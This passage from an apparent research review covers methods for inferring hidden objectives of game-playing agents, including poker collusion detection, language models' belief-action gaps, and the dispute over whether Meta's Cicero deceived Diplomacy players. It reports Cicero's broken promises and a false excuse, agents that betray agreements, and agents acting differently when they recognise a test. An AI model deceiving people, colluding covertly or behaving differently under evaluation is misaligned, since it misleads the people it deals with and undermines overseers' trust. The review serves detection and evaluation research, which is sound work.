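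With *d* features and *K* responses after the warm-up, the leader's loss from using the estimated reward is, with high probability, at most of order *d*/√*K*, ignoring logarithmic terms. The researchers also prove that no method can do better than order √(*d*/*K*) on the hardest games. Both bounds halve when *K* quadruples. The upper bound requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with λ and the size of the rewards. For the main experiment, the formula gives a warm-up of roughly 100,000 responses, before constants and logarithms. The researchers used 50 or none, and the choice made little difference.

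That experiment simulated Lobéké National Park in Cameroon with a model based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers chose how often to use each of 23 patrol schedules, and poachers responded by choosing one of 23 locations. The poachers' true reward was the value of the location, reduced by up to two thirds if a patrol covered it. The algorithm was given the features that might matter and estimated three weights, for the location's value, the patrol coverage and the combination of the two.

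The researchers compared the active algorithm with methods that chose patrols at random and methods that used data from a single expert patrol, in tests with 1,600 poacher choices and 50 repetitions. The active algorithm roughly matched or beat all of them, including a version of Liao and colleagues' two-step method that was given twice as many moves. For the rangers' original objective, the best method using an expert patrol was nearly as good. The active algorithm's advantage was clearer when the researchers gave the rangers ten new objectives, such as protecting particular areas, and reused the estimated poacher reward without collecting more data. This makes sense because new objectives require new patrols, and data from one patrol mainly shows how poachers respond to that patrol.

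A smaller test shows why a leader that only plays to win may not learn the follower's reward. Only one of the leader's moves affected that reward. That move earned the leader 0.88 on average, while every other move always earned 0.75. A leader that assumed the follower was indifferent would expect only 0.5 from the informative move, so it would avoid that move and never discover the mistake. The active algorithm learned the reward quickly, while random probing did worse as the number of uninformative moves grew.

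In these experiments, the algorithm recovered a goal as reward weights. But the researchers had supplied the features and λ, and the simulated followers acted exactly according to the assumed formula. The researchers also measured success mainly by how well the leader played using the estimate.

### Steering a person towards a revealing choice

An observer with a short list of candidate goals can look for a situation in which those goals call for different actions. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Yu, Levy and colleagues, 2023), a leader chooses its own path so that the follower's path will differ as much as possible depending on which candidate objective the follower has. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that share a task with a person.

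The robot has a list of possible goals and, for each, a set of ways a person might pursue it. In each situation, it predicts the person's next actions under each goal, compares the predictions for every pair of goals, and adds up the differences. A situation with a high total is a *critical decision point*. The robot looks several moves ahead and chooses an action that makes progress on the task while leading the person towards such a point.

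In one test, a robot and a simulated person took turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knew which. Salad and stew share many ingredients, so fetching them reveals little. If the robot finishes fetching the shared ingredients, the person has to start combining them, and putting the kale in a bowl or a pan shows whether the meal is salad or stew. An average meal took 18.7 steps. The robot's mistakes added 0.70 steps when it steered the person this way, compared with 7.02 for a robot that maximised information gain and 11.0 for one that updated its beliefs without steering the person. The information-maximising robot tended to commit too early to specific actions, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie.

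In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot had to find out which of several known routes a hider was following. The hider would flee if it saw the robot, and how it fled revealed little about its route. The robot therefore showed itself to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched where the hider went next. In a physical test, it caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, compared with 39 steps more for searching at random and 24 more for simply chasing the hider.

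The cooking robot inferred a goal from a known list, whereas the hide-and-seek robot already knew that the hider wanted to escape and inferred the route. Neither test involved independent human participants, as the people were either simulated or played by a researcher. The method also assumes that people make no mistakes and don't change their goals. A real cook who put kale in the wrong container could mislead the robot when it was relying most on a single action.

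### Learning a reward while playing

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* studies how an agent should act to learn a shared reward as quickly as possible. The learner in the StarCraft II test by Mao and colleagues, described earlier, chooses its moves to earn reward rather than to gain information. But its play changes as its estimates improve, so it sees its partner respond to more than one way of playing.

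The researchers compared this learner with one that inferred the reward from demonstrations made with the learner's initial reward function. In the StarCraft battle, the interactive learner scored 18.87 and the other scored 17.56. The gap was much larger in a simulation where a robot and a person with different objectives moved around each other. The robot scored −21.09 with interactive learning, −101.45 without it, and −20.22 when the rewards were known.

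These results suggest that how a partner responds to one initial way of playing can be a poor guide to how it will respond to another. The method estimates a reward, so it tries to identify a goal and not only a strategy, but good play alone doesn't confirm the estimate. The partner in the StarCraft battle also had no reason to mislead the learner.

### Reconstructing a strategy by experiment

Language models can also design and run probes themselves. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to reconstruct 75 hidden programs, some over 400 lines long. The programs played five games, including poker and BattleSnake, in which snakes move around a grid and eat food. In each of five rounds, a model saw 20 games between the hidden program and various opponents. It could also write up to five opponents of its own to test how the program would react. It then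 submitted a program meant to choose the same moves.

The researchers compared the two programs' moves in held-out games. They gave partial credit for near misses, so a poker bet of 90 chips instead of 100 counted as much closer than a fold. Compared with a simple starter program, the best model, GPT-5, reduced average error by 72%, and the weakest reduced it by 34%. GPT-5.5's remaining error fell from 0.15 to 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the researchers gave it a better coding tool and let it reason for longer.

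Probes helped less than one might expect from the calculation at the start of this section. They reduced GPT-5's average error from 0.16 to 0.15 and DeepSeek v4 Pro's from 0.26 to 0.20. Two weaker models gained almost nothing on average, and one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, did worse with probes in BattleSnake, where its error was 0.32 with them and 0.21 without. One reason for the small gains may be that even the models without probes saw the program play many different opponents, which already provided much of the variety probes are meant to add. The quality of the probes also mattered. GPT-5 wrote a snake that avoided collisions so that games would last longer and reach more varied positions, whereas GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing.

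The researchers then tested whether the reconstructed programs were useful by having five models try to write programs that would beat a hidden program. In the *blind* condition, the models knew only the rules of the game. In the *recovered* condition, they also had the reconstructed program, and in the *oracle* condition, they had the real one. Every model won most often in the oracle condition and least often in the blind condition. Models that did badly in the blind condition gained the most from the extra information.

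These models recovered a strategy rather than an objective. For example, GPT-5 concluded that one snake avoided unsafe squares, moved towards the nearest food and preferred vertical moves when two routes were equally good. That rule predicts many of the snake's moves, but it fits both an agent that wants food for its own sake and one that eats to survive and win. To tell these apart, an observer would need a position in which taking the food makes the snake more likely to lose.

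### Designing a probe

Changing the opponent is often the easiest way to learn more, because each new mix of opponent moves gives new equations for the agent's payoffs. Suppose a game has one round, the opponent has three possible moves, the agent knows the opponent's strategy, and the observer knows λ. Three suitably different opponents are then enough to determine every payoff difference that can affect the agent's choices. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues find in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards learned in a simple way can produce poor behaviour when the other players differ from those in training. An observer should therefore leave some opponents out of the inference and check whether the inferred objective predicts the agent's play against them.

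Changing the payoffs can show how much an agent values a side objective. Suppose an agent keeps building Stalkers when this lowers its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but stops when the reduction would be 15 points. If the agent understands these effects, Stalkers are worth between 5 and 15 points of winning probability to it. The observer can narrow the range by testing reductions in between.

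Changing the size of a prize helps only if the agent can detect the change. An observer can tell a language model that a prize has doubled, but a trained game-playing program may have no input that represents the prize. It will then play as before, and the observer can't infer from this how much it values the prize. For such a program, the observer can instead change the map or the opponent so that the prize is easier or harder to win.

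The most direct way to test for a side objective is to create situations where it conflicts with winning. In the earlier example, an agent may have a bonus for building Stalkers. If it does, reaching odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the bonus takes about 20 games against opponents who are vulnerable to Stalkers, but only about two against opponents who can easily destroy them.

### How probes can mislead

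A probe may put an agent in a situation so unlike its training that it no longer plays competently. When the observer's predictions under the candidate objectives differ sharply, such play can quickly mislead the observer. Suppose the observer expects the agent to make a move with probability 0.90 under the true objective and 0.50 under its rival, but the confused agent chooses at random. The record will then favour the rival by about 0.51 nats per decision, and after nine decisions the observer would typically have odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the wrong objective.

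One safeguard is a control situation that has the same unfamiliar features as the test but in which every candidate objective leads to the same move. For example, before testing an agent's interest in Stalkers on an unfamiliar map, an observer should check that the agent can navigate the map and win an easy battle there. If the agent fails the control, its behaviour in the test is weak evidence about its objective.

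Agents may also change their behaviour in response to the probes. The programs in RevengeBench were fixed, and the followers studied by Bergerault and colleagues responded only to the leader's current strategy. A real poacher who realised that rangers were learning from its choices might visit poor locations for a while so that future patrols would leave the best ones unguarded. An observer who treated each visit as a response only to the current patrols would overestimate how much the poacher valued the poor locations. An agent may also behave differently simply because it recognises a probe as a test.

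Changes from ordinary learning are easier to control in software than in people. An observer can restore the same saved copy of an agent before each probe and erase its memory of earlier ones. If that isn't possible, the observer can vary the order of the probes and repeat the first one at the end. A different response to the repeated probe may be due to chance, but if the difference is consistent, the observer can no longer treat the record as the behaviour of one unchanging agent.

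## Separating style, luck and side goals in poker

In poker, the official objective is known, and an observer asks whether a player's moves suggest another, such as protecting its remaining chips, entertaining the table or enriching a partner. Most unusual play comes from differences in style or the randomness of the cards, but the folded hands that would explain a decision usually stay hidden.

### Bluffing rates in Kuhn poker

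Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to show exactly how much variety in style the official objective allows. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player can check (pass without betting) or bet another chip. After a bet, the second player must call (match the bet) or fold. After a check, the second player can check too or bet, in which case the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

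At equilibrium, the first player bets the Jack with some probability *a*, bets the King with probability 3*a*, and never bets the Queen. Since 3*a* can't exceed 1, *a* can be anything from 0 to 1/3. The three-to-one ratio makes calling and folding equally good for a second player who holds the Queen. Folding to a bet loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, so it also loses one chip on average when a quarter of the bets are bluffs with the Jack.

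*Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) explains that every value of *a* in this range gives the first player the same average result, a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand. One player may never bluff with the Jack and another may bluff a third of the time, although both want only chips. So different bluffing rates within the range are not evidence of different goals.

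Rates outside the range can be just as uninformative. An equilibrium second player always calls with the King and calls with the Queen a third of the time. Against this opponent, betting the Jack loses one chip on average, and so does checking and then folding. An agent whose payoff includes an extra 0.01 chips for every bluff will therefore bluff with every Jack, and so will an agent that gets an extra 0.5 chips, so you can't tell from their play how large the bonus is. An agent with no bonus could also bluff with every Jack, since it would lose no more on average than by checking and folding.

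To measure the bonus, an observer has to make bluffing lose chips. If the second player calls with the Queen half the time, each bluff loses the first player 0.25 chips on average compared with checking. If the second player always calls, each bluff loses a full chip. If an agent knows these rates and bluffs against the opponent who calls half the time but not the one who always calls, it values a bluff at between 0.25 and 1 chip.

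A style may also help a player learn. Hoehn and colleagues had a program use the early hands of a match to learn its opponent's strategy and the rest to exploit it. The program did better when it played an equilibrium strategy with *a* above about 0.23 during the learning phase, because frequent betting revealed more about how the opponent responded. An observer might have mistaken this frequent betting for a love of bluffing. Although the opponent's strategy had only two unknown numbers, the best method still needed about 200 hands to come close to the most profitable response against a typical opponent.

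### When folded hands stay hidden

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, which they first presented in 2005, apply Bayes' rule to an opponent's whole strategy. When a hand ends with both players showing their cards, they multiply the move probabilities as usual. When someone folds, they have to add up these products for every set of cards the opponent could have held:

P(moves | strategy) ∝ Σ P(moves | cards, strategy), summed over the possible cards.

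This sum loses much of the evidence. Suppose player A has a strong hand a third of the time. When B raises, an honest A folds every weak hand and 5% of strong ones, while an A colluding with B folds everything. An honest A therefore folds with probability 0.68 and a colluding A with probability 1, so a fold with hidden cards multiplies the odds of collusion by about 1.5. If A has to show the cards, folding a strong hand multiplies the odds by 20, and folding a weak one doesn't change them. About eight hidden folds provide as much evidence as one revealed fold of a strong hand.

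Southey and colleagues tested their method on Leduc hold'em, a simplified game with six cards and two betting rounds. Before each match, their program drew 1,000 random strategies as candidates. Within 20 hands, it assigned almost all the probability to one of them, even against an equilibrium player whose strategy the sample was unlikely to contain. The high probability meant only that this candidate fitted the opponent's play better than the other 999. Still, against opponents drawn from the same distribution as the candidates, the method won more over 200 hands than Vexbot, which relied on counting how often the opponent had made each move.

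Vexbot's only objective was to win, but it could get stuck folding in the way described earlier for A. It could wrongly infer from a few hands that its opponent always held the winning cards, and then fold too often to correct the error.

In full Texas hold'em, a player rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so a program must generalise across situations. The researchers had an expert describe strategies with five kinds of number, such as how often a player bluffs relative to the equilibrium rate and how often it disguises a strong hand by betting little. After 200 hands, their program was only slightly ahead of Vexbot. All five numbers describe style, so if an opponent had wanted to help someone or conserve its chips, the program would have recorded this as an unusual rate of folding or bluffing.

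### Removing the luck of the cards

Chips won and lost are even noisier evidence than moves. One remedy is *duplicate* poker. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of language models play each sequence of 100 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. If one model wins 30 chips with a strong hand and its rival wins 50 with the same hand, the first did worse by 20, even though it won the pot. Some luck remains, because the two matches diverge as the models make different moves.

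Another remedy is to estimate, with a value function, how many chips each player can expect before and after every card. The change is luck, and an evaluator can subtract it from the result. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, report results obtained with a method of this kind called AIVAT. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lost 204 thousandths of a big blind per hand to GTO Wizard, a program that plays close to equilibrium, with a margin of error of 44. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as poker's unit of account.)

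Small samples without such corrections provide little information. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) ran 50 tournaments among seven language models, 1,000 hands in total. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 15,730 chips ahead, but the four models in the middle of the rankings were statistically tied. Even a precise measurement of a player's losses doesn't explain them, since a weak player and a player with another objective can both lose steadily.

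### Players with little to exploit

An opponent modeller can learn little from the play of the best-known poker programs. Libratus beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, and Pluribus did so at six-player tables. Singla and colleagues describe both as aiming for equilibrium rather than looking for a particular opponent's mistakes. Li and colleagues put Libratus's computation at more than 15 million core-hours.

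If two players alternate seats in a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. So even a perfect model of an equilibrium player can't produce an average profit, which is why Southey and colleagues' program could not make one. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand to an equilibrium opponent with any strategy that avoids obvious blunders, so knowing exactly how often the opponent calls with the Queen doesn't help. Programs for larger games only approximate an equilibrium, but they can come very close. For two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, researchers had computed a strategy by 2015 that loses only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand to the best possible counter-strategy.

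Pluribus has no such guarantee, because two opponents at a larger table can gain at a third player's expense. An equilibrium with more than two players can also leave room for favouritism. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker with a fourth card, the second player has the same small loss in every equilibrium of one family, but can shift winnings between the other two players. The second player could therefore enrich a partner without making a mistake or losing more, and a search for bad moves would not reveal it.

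### Collusion as a concealed objective

Collusion is the clearest case of a concealed objective in poker. A colluder appears to play for itself but also values another player's chips. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, look for the effects of collusion, so they don't need a list of suspicious moves. They distinguish collusion from cheating, such as telling a partner what cards one holds. *Collusion detection in online bridge* (2010) calls such illicit exchanges a major unsolved security problem in bridge. But bridge partners openly share an objective, and those who cheat conceal the exchange of information.

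The method measures what each player's moves do to everyone's expected winnings. If V*ⱼ* is the value function for player *j*, then

effect of *k* on *j* = Σ (V*ⱼ* after the move − V*ⱼ* before the move), summed over *k*'s moves.

To compute these values, Mazrooei and colleagues assume that everyone plays the rest of the hand with the same fixed strategy. The calculation uses all the private cards, including folded ones. A poker site has this information, but the other players at the table don't.

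The researchers illustrate the method with the following table for one hand, shown here with a misprint corrected.

| | A's moves | B's moves | C's moves | Cards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect on A** | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| **Effect on B** | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| **Effect on C** | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

A's moves lost A 3 chips and gained B 8, while B's moves lost B 6 and gained A 13. This pattern is not visible in the totals, where A and B both lost and C won. C won because of its cards, which were worth 45 chips.

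The researchers compute two scores for each pair from the table. The *total impact* score adds up the chips that the pair's moves gained or lost for the two players, which for A and B is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. The *marginal impact* score compares how each player's moves affected its partner with how they affected the others. A's moves were 13 chips better for B than for C, and B's were 20 chips better for A than for C, so the score is 13 + 20 = 33. Both scores are negative for the other two pairs.

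Mazrooei and colleagues had no suitable set of human games with known colluders, so they computed strategies for agents with a planted objective, which was to maximize their own winnings plus 0.9 times their partner's. Their 14 agents included one pair of strong colluders, one pair of weak colluders and four "accidental colluders", which always played as if colluding with whoever sat on one particular side of them. The accidental colluders represented poor players who help others without meaning to. Every possible trio of agents played a million hands of a shortened version of hold'em.

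Winnings alone would have been a poor guide to who was colluding. The strong colluders won the most, but honest strong players were close behind. The weak colluders lost money overall, though less than the other weak players.

The collusion scores did much better. The researchers ranked all 91 pairs by each of the two scores under each of two value functions, giving four rankings. The strong colluders came first or second in every ranking, and the weak colluders came between second and fourth. With only 100,000 hands per trio, the strong colluders came first on both scores, and the weak colluders came third on one and fourth on the other.

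The other two places in the top four always went to accidental colluders. One of these pairs scored higher on marginal impact than the strong colluders, at 0.120 big blinds per hand compared with 0.109. An investigator who flagged the top four pairs would have caught both guilty pairs but also accused two of the 89 innocent pairs, or about 2%. If only one pair in a thousand colluded on a real site, the same error rate would produce about 22 false accusations for every colluding pair. The true rate could be lower or higher, because the researchers deliberately included the accidental colluders. They recommend using the scores to decide whom to investigate, and do not treat them as proof.

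A high score shows that one player's moves benefit another, but not that the player intends this. A sensible next test would be to change the seats. A player with a secret partner should favour that partner from any seat, while an accidental colluder should favour whoever sits in the same position relative to them.

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, use mutual information, which measures how much one player's actions reveal about another's. They report that this measure detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors and worked in poker. It doesn't require an estimate of what each move was worth, but this also means a high value doesn't by itself show who benefited.

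### Language models at the poker table

Game Arena's poker matches, the largest of the 2026 evaluations, avoided the problem of hidden folds because the organisers revealed both players' private cards after every hand, even when someone had folded. Ten models available in February 2026 played two-player no-limit hold'em, with 20,000 hands for each pair and 900,000 in all. The models could see up to 99 earlier hands against the same opponent and adapt to its habits.

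Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues prompted the models to maximise their expected winnings, because a model might otherwise reasonably choose another objective, such as protecting its chips or being entertaining. The instruction makes those objectives less likely, but it doesn't make the models' styles easy to interpret.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Hands in which it chose to put money in | Folds to an opening raise |
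|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 96% | 8% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 89% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 55% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 90% | 21% |

On these two measures of style, o3 and GPT-5 mini are almost identical, yet their results differ by about 125 big blinds per 100 hands. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's frequent folding could mean that it was protecting its chips or that it overrated its opponent's hands. To help tell which, an observer could compare how often it folds to small and large bets that offer the same odds. A player protecting its chips should fold more often to the large bets, but one that overrates its opponent's hands would not necessarily do so.

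Poker Arena tries to measure how well models read their opponents. Half of the score depends on how much a model's mix of folds, calls and raises changes from one opponent to another. For the other half, language models grade the player's written reasoning, giving full marks when the player names an opponent's habit in it and adjusts to that habit. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.46 out of 1. Even the first half is indirect evidence of reading an opponent, since a model may play differently because it happened to have better cards or a better seat against one of them.

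Singla and colleagues also found that they couldn't tell a bluff from an accidental bet with a weak hand using only the record of moves. They therefore had a language model judge whether the player's reasoning showed that it knew its hand was weak. Grok 4 passed this test on all six of its bluffs, though the researchers wanted at least 20 for a reliable score.

### When moves don't follow from beliefs

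Most methods for inferring objectives assume that a player forms a belief about its situation and then chooses a move that suits both the belief and its objective. Language models can go wrong at the first step by misreading their own cards. Li and colleagues describe a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but wrote that it had a king and a queen and no pair. If it had folded, an observer who knew the cards could have thought it was deliberately letting the opponent win.

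Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that a language model can encode more information about an opponent's hidden card than it reports. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in several games, including a version of Kuhn poker with three players and 20 cards. They trained a linear model to predict the hidden card from the language model's internal activations. These predictions were more accurate than the answers the language model gave when asked. The researchers call the information recovered this way the model's internal belief.

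They then changed the activations to suggest that the opponent held a higher card, and checked whether the model's play shifted toward how it plays against an actual higher card. When gpt-oss 20B played poker, it did so about half the time, no better than chance. The clearest evidence that models fail to use their beliefs comes from repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. In about 95% of those games, the best response to the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's actual play.

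Part of the explanation was a bias towards the letter A. Llama 3.1 often chose the better action with a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but much less reliably when it was labelled B. An observer could easily mistake this bias for a preference for the action itself. Suppose a model chooses the better action 90% of the time when it is A and 60% when it is B, and the better action always pays one point more. The quantal response formula fits these choices perfectly if λ is 1.3 and the letter A adds 0.7 points to an action's value. Swapping the labels reveals the mistake, because the apparent preference moves with the letter to the other action.

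In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) report a similar inconsistency in smaller models playing five games, including Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. They asked each model for its belief about the opponent's hidden state separately from its move. The models put between 39% and 53% of their probability on a best response to their stated belief, compared with 36% to 38% by chance. In 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, an equilibrium player would vary its moves with the situation, but in 10 of these the model never did. They caution that a model may have acted on a belief other than the one it stated.

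For these models, even knowing what a player believes isn't enough to infer what it wants. Suppose A is a language model, and its activations show that it expects B to be bluffing. If A always acted on its beliefs, folding a strong hand would be good evidence that it wanted B to win. But if the belief has little influence on the move, A may fold without wanting B to win. The problem may be smaller in stronger models. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's actions largely matched its beliefs in games with two actions, but less so in games with three.

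The observer can still compare A's play against B with its play against C, using hands with the same cards and bets but with the opponents' names and seats swapped. A general failure to act on beliefs should affect A's play against both opponents, while a wish to help B should affect only its play against B. But the observer needs more hands to detect favouritism if A has such a failure. Suppose an accomplice folds 60% of its strong hands to B. If A folds only 5% of its strong hands to C, the observer needs about four strong hands against B to reach odds of 100 to 1 that A is favouring B. If A is erratic and folds 30% of them to C, the observer needs about 24.

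## Comparing words with moves in Diplomacy and bargaining

Negotiation gives an observer a record of what an agent said to compare with its moves. Suppose France promises to support an English fleet and then attacks it. France may have made the promise to mislead England, or it may instead have changed its mind after hearing from Germany, written an invalid order, or lost track of the promise.

Unlike in games with secret teams, all players in Diplomacy have the same official objective, and the rules allow them to lie. A lie in Diplomacy therefore usually hides a player's plan rather than their goal. In bargaining, each player has private values for the items, so a false message can misrepresent the player's objective.

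### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, played Diplomacy while negotiating with people in English. Across 40 online games, it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than once.

Its reward was its share of the final score. An outright winner takes everything. Otherwise, the survivors share the points in proportion to the squares of their centre counts, so players with 16, 10 and 8 centres get 61%, 24% and 15%. Taking one centre from the second player raises the leader's share to 67%. The reward does not depend on telling the truth or on how an ally does.

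The reward alone did not determine Cicero's moves, though. Its planner started from a model that imitated human players, and departed from human habits only when the expected gain was large enough. Roughly,

P(move) ∝ h(move) × exp(λ*u*(move)),

where h is the probability that a human would make the move and *u* is its average payoff. This is the quantal response formula weighted by human habit. Suppose people in some position keep an alliance 80% of the time, breaking it would earn 1 point more, and λ is 1. The formula then gives a 60% chance of keeping the alliance. An observer who left out the human weighting would conclude that keeping the alliance was worth 0.39 points more to Cicero, when it was really worth 1 point less.

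Before writing to another player, Cicero predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversation so far. It chose its own intended moves for that turn and plausible moves for the recipient that would benefit Cicero. A language model then wrote a message consistent with both sets of moves. Filters removed nonsense and messages likely to hurt Cicero's position, such as a warning to a player it was about to attack. Cicero planned again as replies arrived, and its orders came from the latest plan.

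When Cicero told another player what it would do that turn, the message normally matched its intention at the time. But Cicero could keep quiet about an attack, and it could change its plan after sending the message.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

*AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%* (Cross, 2026) quotes descriptions of Cicero as designed to be "largely honest and helpful" and to "never intentionally backstab" its allies, but asserts that Cicero learned to make promises it never intended to keep. Park and colleagues had made a similar argument in *AI Deception* (2024), using transcripts of Cicero's games.

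In one example from Park and colleagues, Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because the plan with Germany came before the promise to England.

The order of events is evidence against replanning, but it is weaker evidence that Cicero planned a lie, because the design tied messages only to the moves Cicero intended for the current turn. A promise about what Cicero would do if someone invaded had no intended move to match, and the language model could have written it just because human players write such reassurances. The design also didn't check statements about anything other than moves. After a ten-minute outage, for example, Cicero said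 it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Part of the disagreement is about what "deception" means. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, whereas Meta's claim was about intention. Cicero could therefore have been deceptive by Park and colleagues' definition even if every statement it made about its current moves was sincere.

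Cicero's design does show that a broken promise doesn't prove Cicero intended to break it. How strongly a broken promise suggests insincerity depends on whether new information arrived between the promise and the orders. Suppose a sincere agent breaks 20% of its promises because it learns something new, and an insincere one breaks 80%. A broken promise then multiplies the odds of insincerity by 4. If no new information arrived, a sincere agent might break only 2% of its promises, and a broken promise would multiply the odds by 40. Someone with access to the program could judge sincerity better by comparing each message with Cicero's plan when it wrote the message.

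On either reading, Cicero was trying to maximise its score. It had no reward for honesty, so an observer who inferred from many truthful messages that it valued the truth would be mistaken. Its results may not have depended much on lying. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and others ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). Cicero consistently outplayed the people but struggled to deceive and persuade them, and the researchers concluded that it relied on strategy.

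### Why the same objective can produce honesty or betrayal

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that make formal agreements about their moves instead of exchanging text. Some agents always kept their agreements. Others, called deviators, accepted agreements and then broke them when doing so was to their advantage.

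There were two kinds of deviator. A simple deviator chose its move as if no agreement existed. A conditional deviator assumed that its partner would keep the agreement and chose the best response. Both broke their word, but only the conditional deviator exploited its partner's trust. An observer might distinguish them by looking for moves that make sense only if the partner keeps the agreement.

Agents that broke agreements did better than agents that always kept them, but their advantage shrank greatly when other agents punished betrayal by working against them. When betrayal is punished this way, an agent that only wants to win has a good reason to keep most of its agreements.

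An agent's honesty depends on how other players would respond to a betrayal, as well as on the agent's objective. To find out whether an agent values keeping its word for its own sake, an observer should look at situations in which nobody can retaliate, such as the last turn of a game that won't be repeated. If the agent keeps a promise there that hurts its chances of winning, and understands that it could safely break it, the objective of winning no longer explains its behavior well.

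### Detecting an offer that is too good to be true

A player who receives a promise has to judge it before seeing the orders. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, present a method for this called CTRL-D, which uses Cicero's value function to calculate what each side would gain or lose if the promise were false. It has four steps:

1. Parse the message into Abstract Meaning Representation, a formal description of who does what, and extract the proposed orders.
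2. Use Cicero's policy to estimate what the players would otherwise do.
3. Calculate three numbers, called Bait, Switch and Edge.
4. Give those numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording to a small neural network, which classifies the message as a lie or not.

Let *u* be a player's expected future reward, given the receiver's move and then the sender's. The three numbers are

Bait = *u*_receiver(follow, keep) − *u*_receiver(own plan, keep),
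Switch = *u*_receiver(follow, keep) − *u*_receiver(follow, betray),
Edge = *u*_sender(follow, betray) − *u*_sender(own plan, betray).

Bait is how much the receiver would gain by following the proposal if the sender kept its promise. Switch is how much the receiver would lose if it followed the proposal and the sender betrayed it. Edge is how much a treacherous sender would gain from the receiver's trust.

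Suppose Austria asks Italy to send its army east against Turkey and promises not to attack Venice. The values in this table are invented.

| Italy's move | Austria's move | Value to Italy | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go east | Leave Venice alone | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Stay home | Leave Venice alone | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Go east | Attack Venice | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Stay home | Attack Venice | 0.18 | 0.15 |

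Bait is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08, so the offer is attractive. Switch is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, so Italy would lose a lot by trusting a false promise. Edge is 0.28 − 0.15 = 0.13, so Austria would gain a lot from that trust. Attacking Venice is Austria's better move only if Italy's army leaves.

These numbers measure how tempting a betrayal is. They would be the same for an Austria that meant to keep its promise, so the classifier has to combine them with the wording of the message. They also depend on the assumption that the sender has the same objective as Cicero. If Austria secretly wanted Italy to win, Edge would be calculated from the wrong payoffs.

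### How well CTRL-D works

Wongkamjan and colleagues used twelve games in which the players marked their own messages as true or false. Of the 17,289 messages, 842 were lies. A keyword search classified 286 of these as lies about moves, the category that suits CTRL-D best. The researchers trained the classifier on a small part of the data and tested it on 1,000 other messages, 80 of which were lies.

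Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are lies, and recall is the share of lies that the method flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected proposals | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging each message directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promised orders with predicted ones | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Earlier neural network using text and the balance of power | 0.263 | 0.171 |

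CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of them lies, and missed the other 61 lies. With so few flagged messages, its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. When Llama judged the messages directly, it flagged 45.5% of them, with a precision of 0.095, barely better than the 0.08 expected from random flagging. The earlier network's precision is uncertain because the paper's results table gives 0.263 but its text gives 0.104.

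CTRL-D missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal it could evaluate. Those 41 were other kinds of lie, such as false expressions of loyalty. CTRL-D's one false alarm was a message from Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word.

The researchers also tried the method on a much larger collection of games between people and Cicero. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages it examined, with a precision of 0.727. However, those players hadn't marked their lies, so reviewers compared each sender's commitments with its final orders. This test would count a sincere promise as deception if the sender later abandoned it. The 0.727 is therefore closer to a measure of how well the method predicts broken commitments, and 0.950 is better evidence of how well it detects intentions.

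### Broken promises by language models

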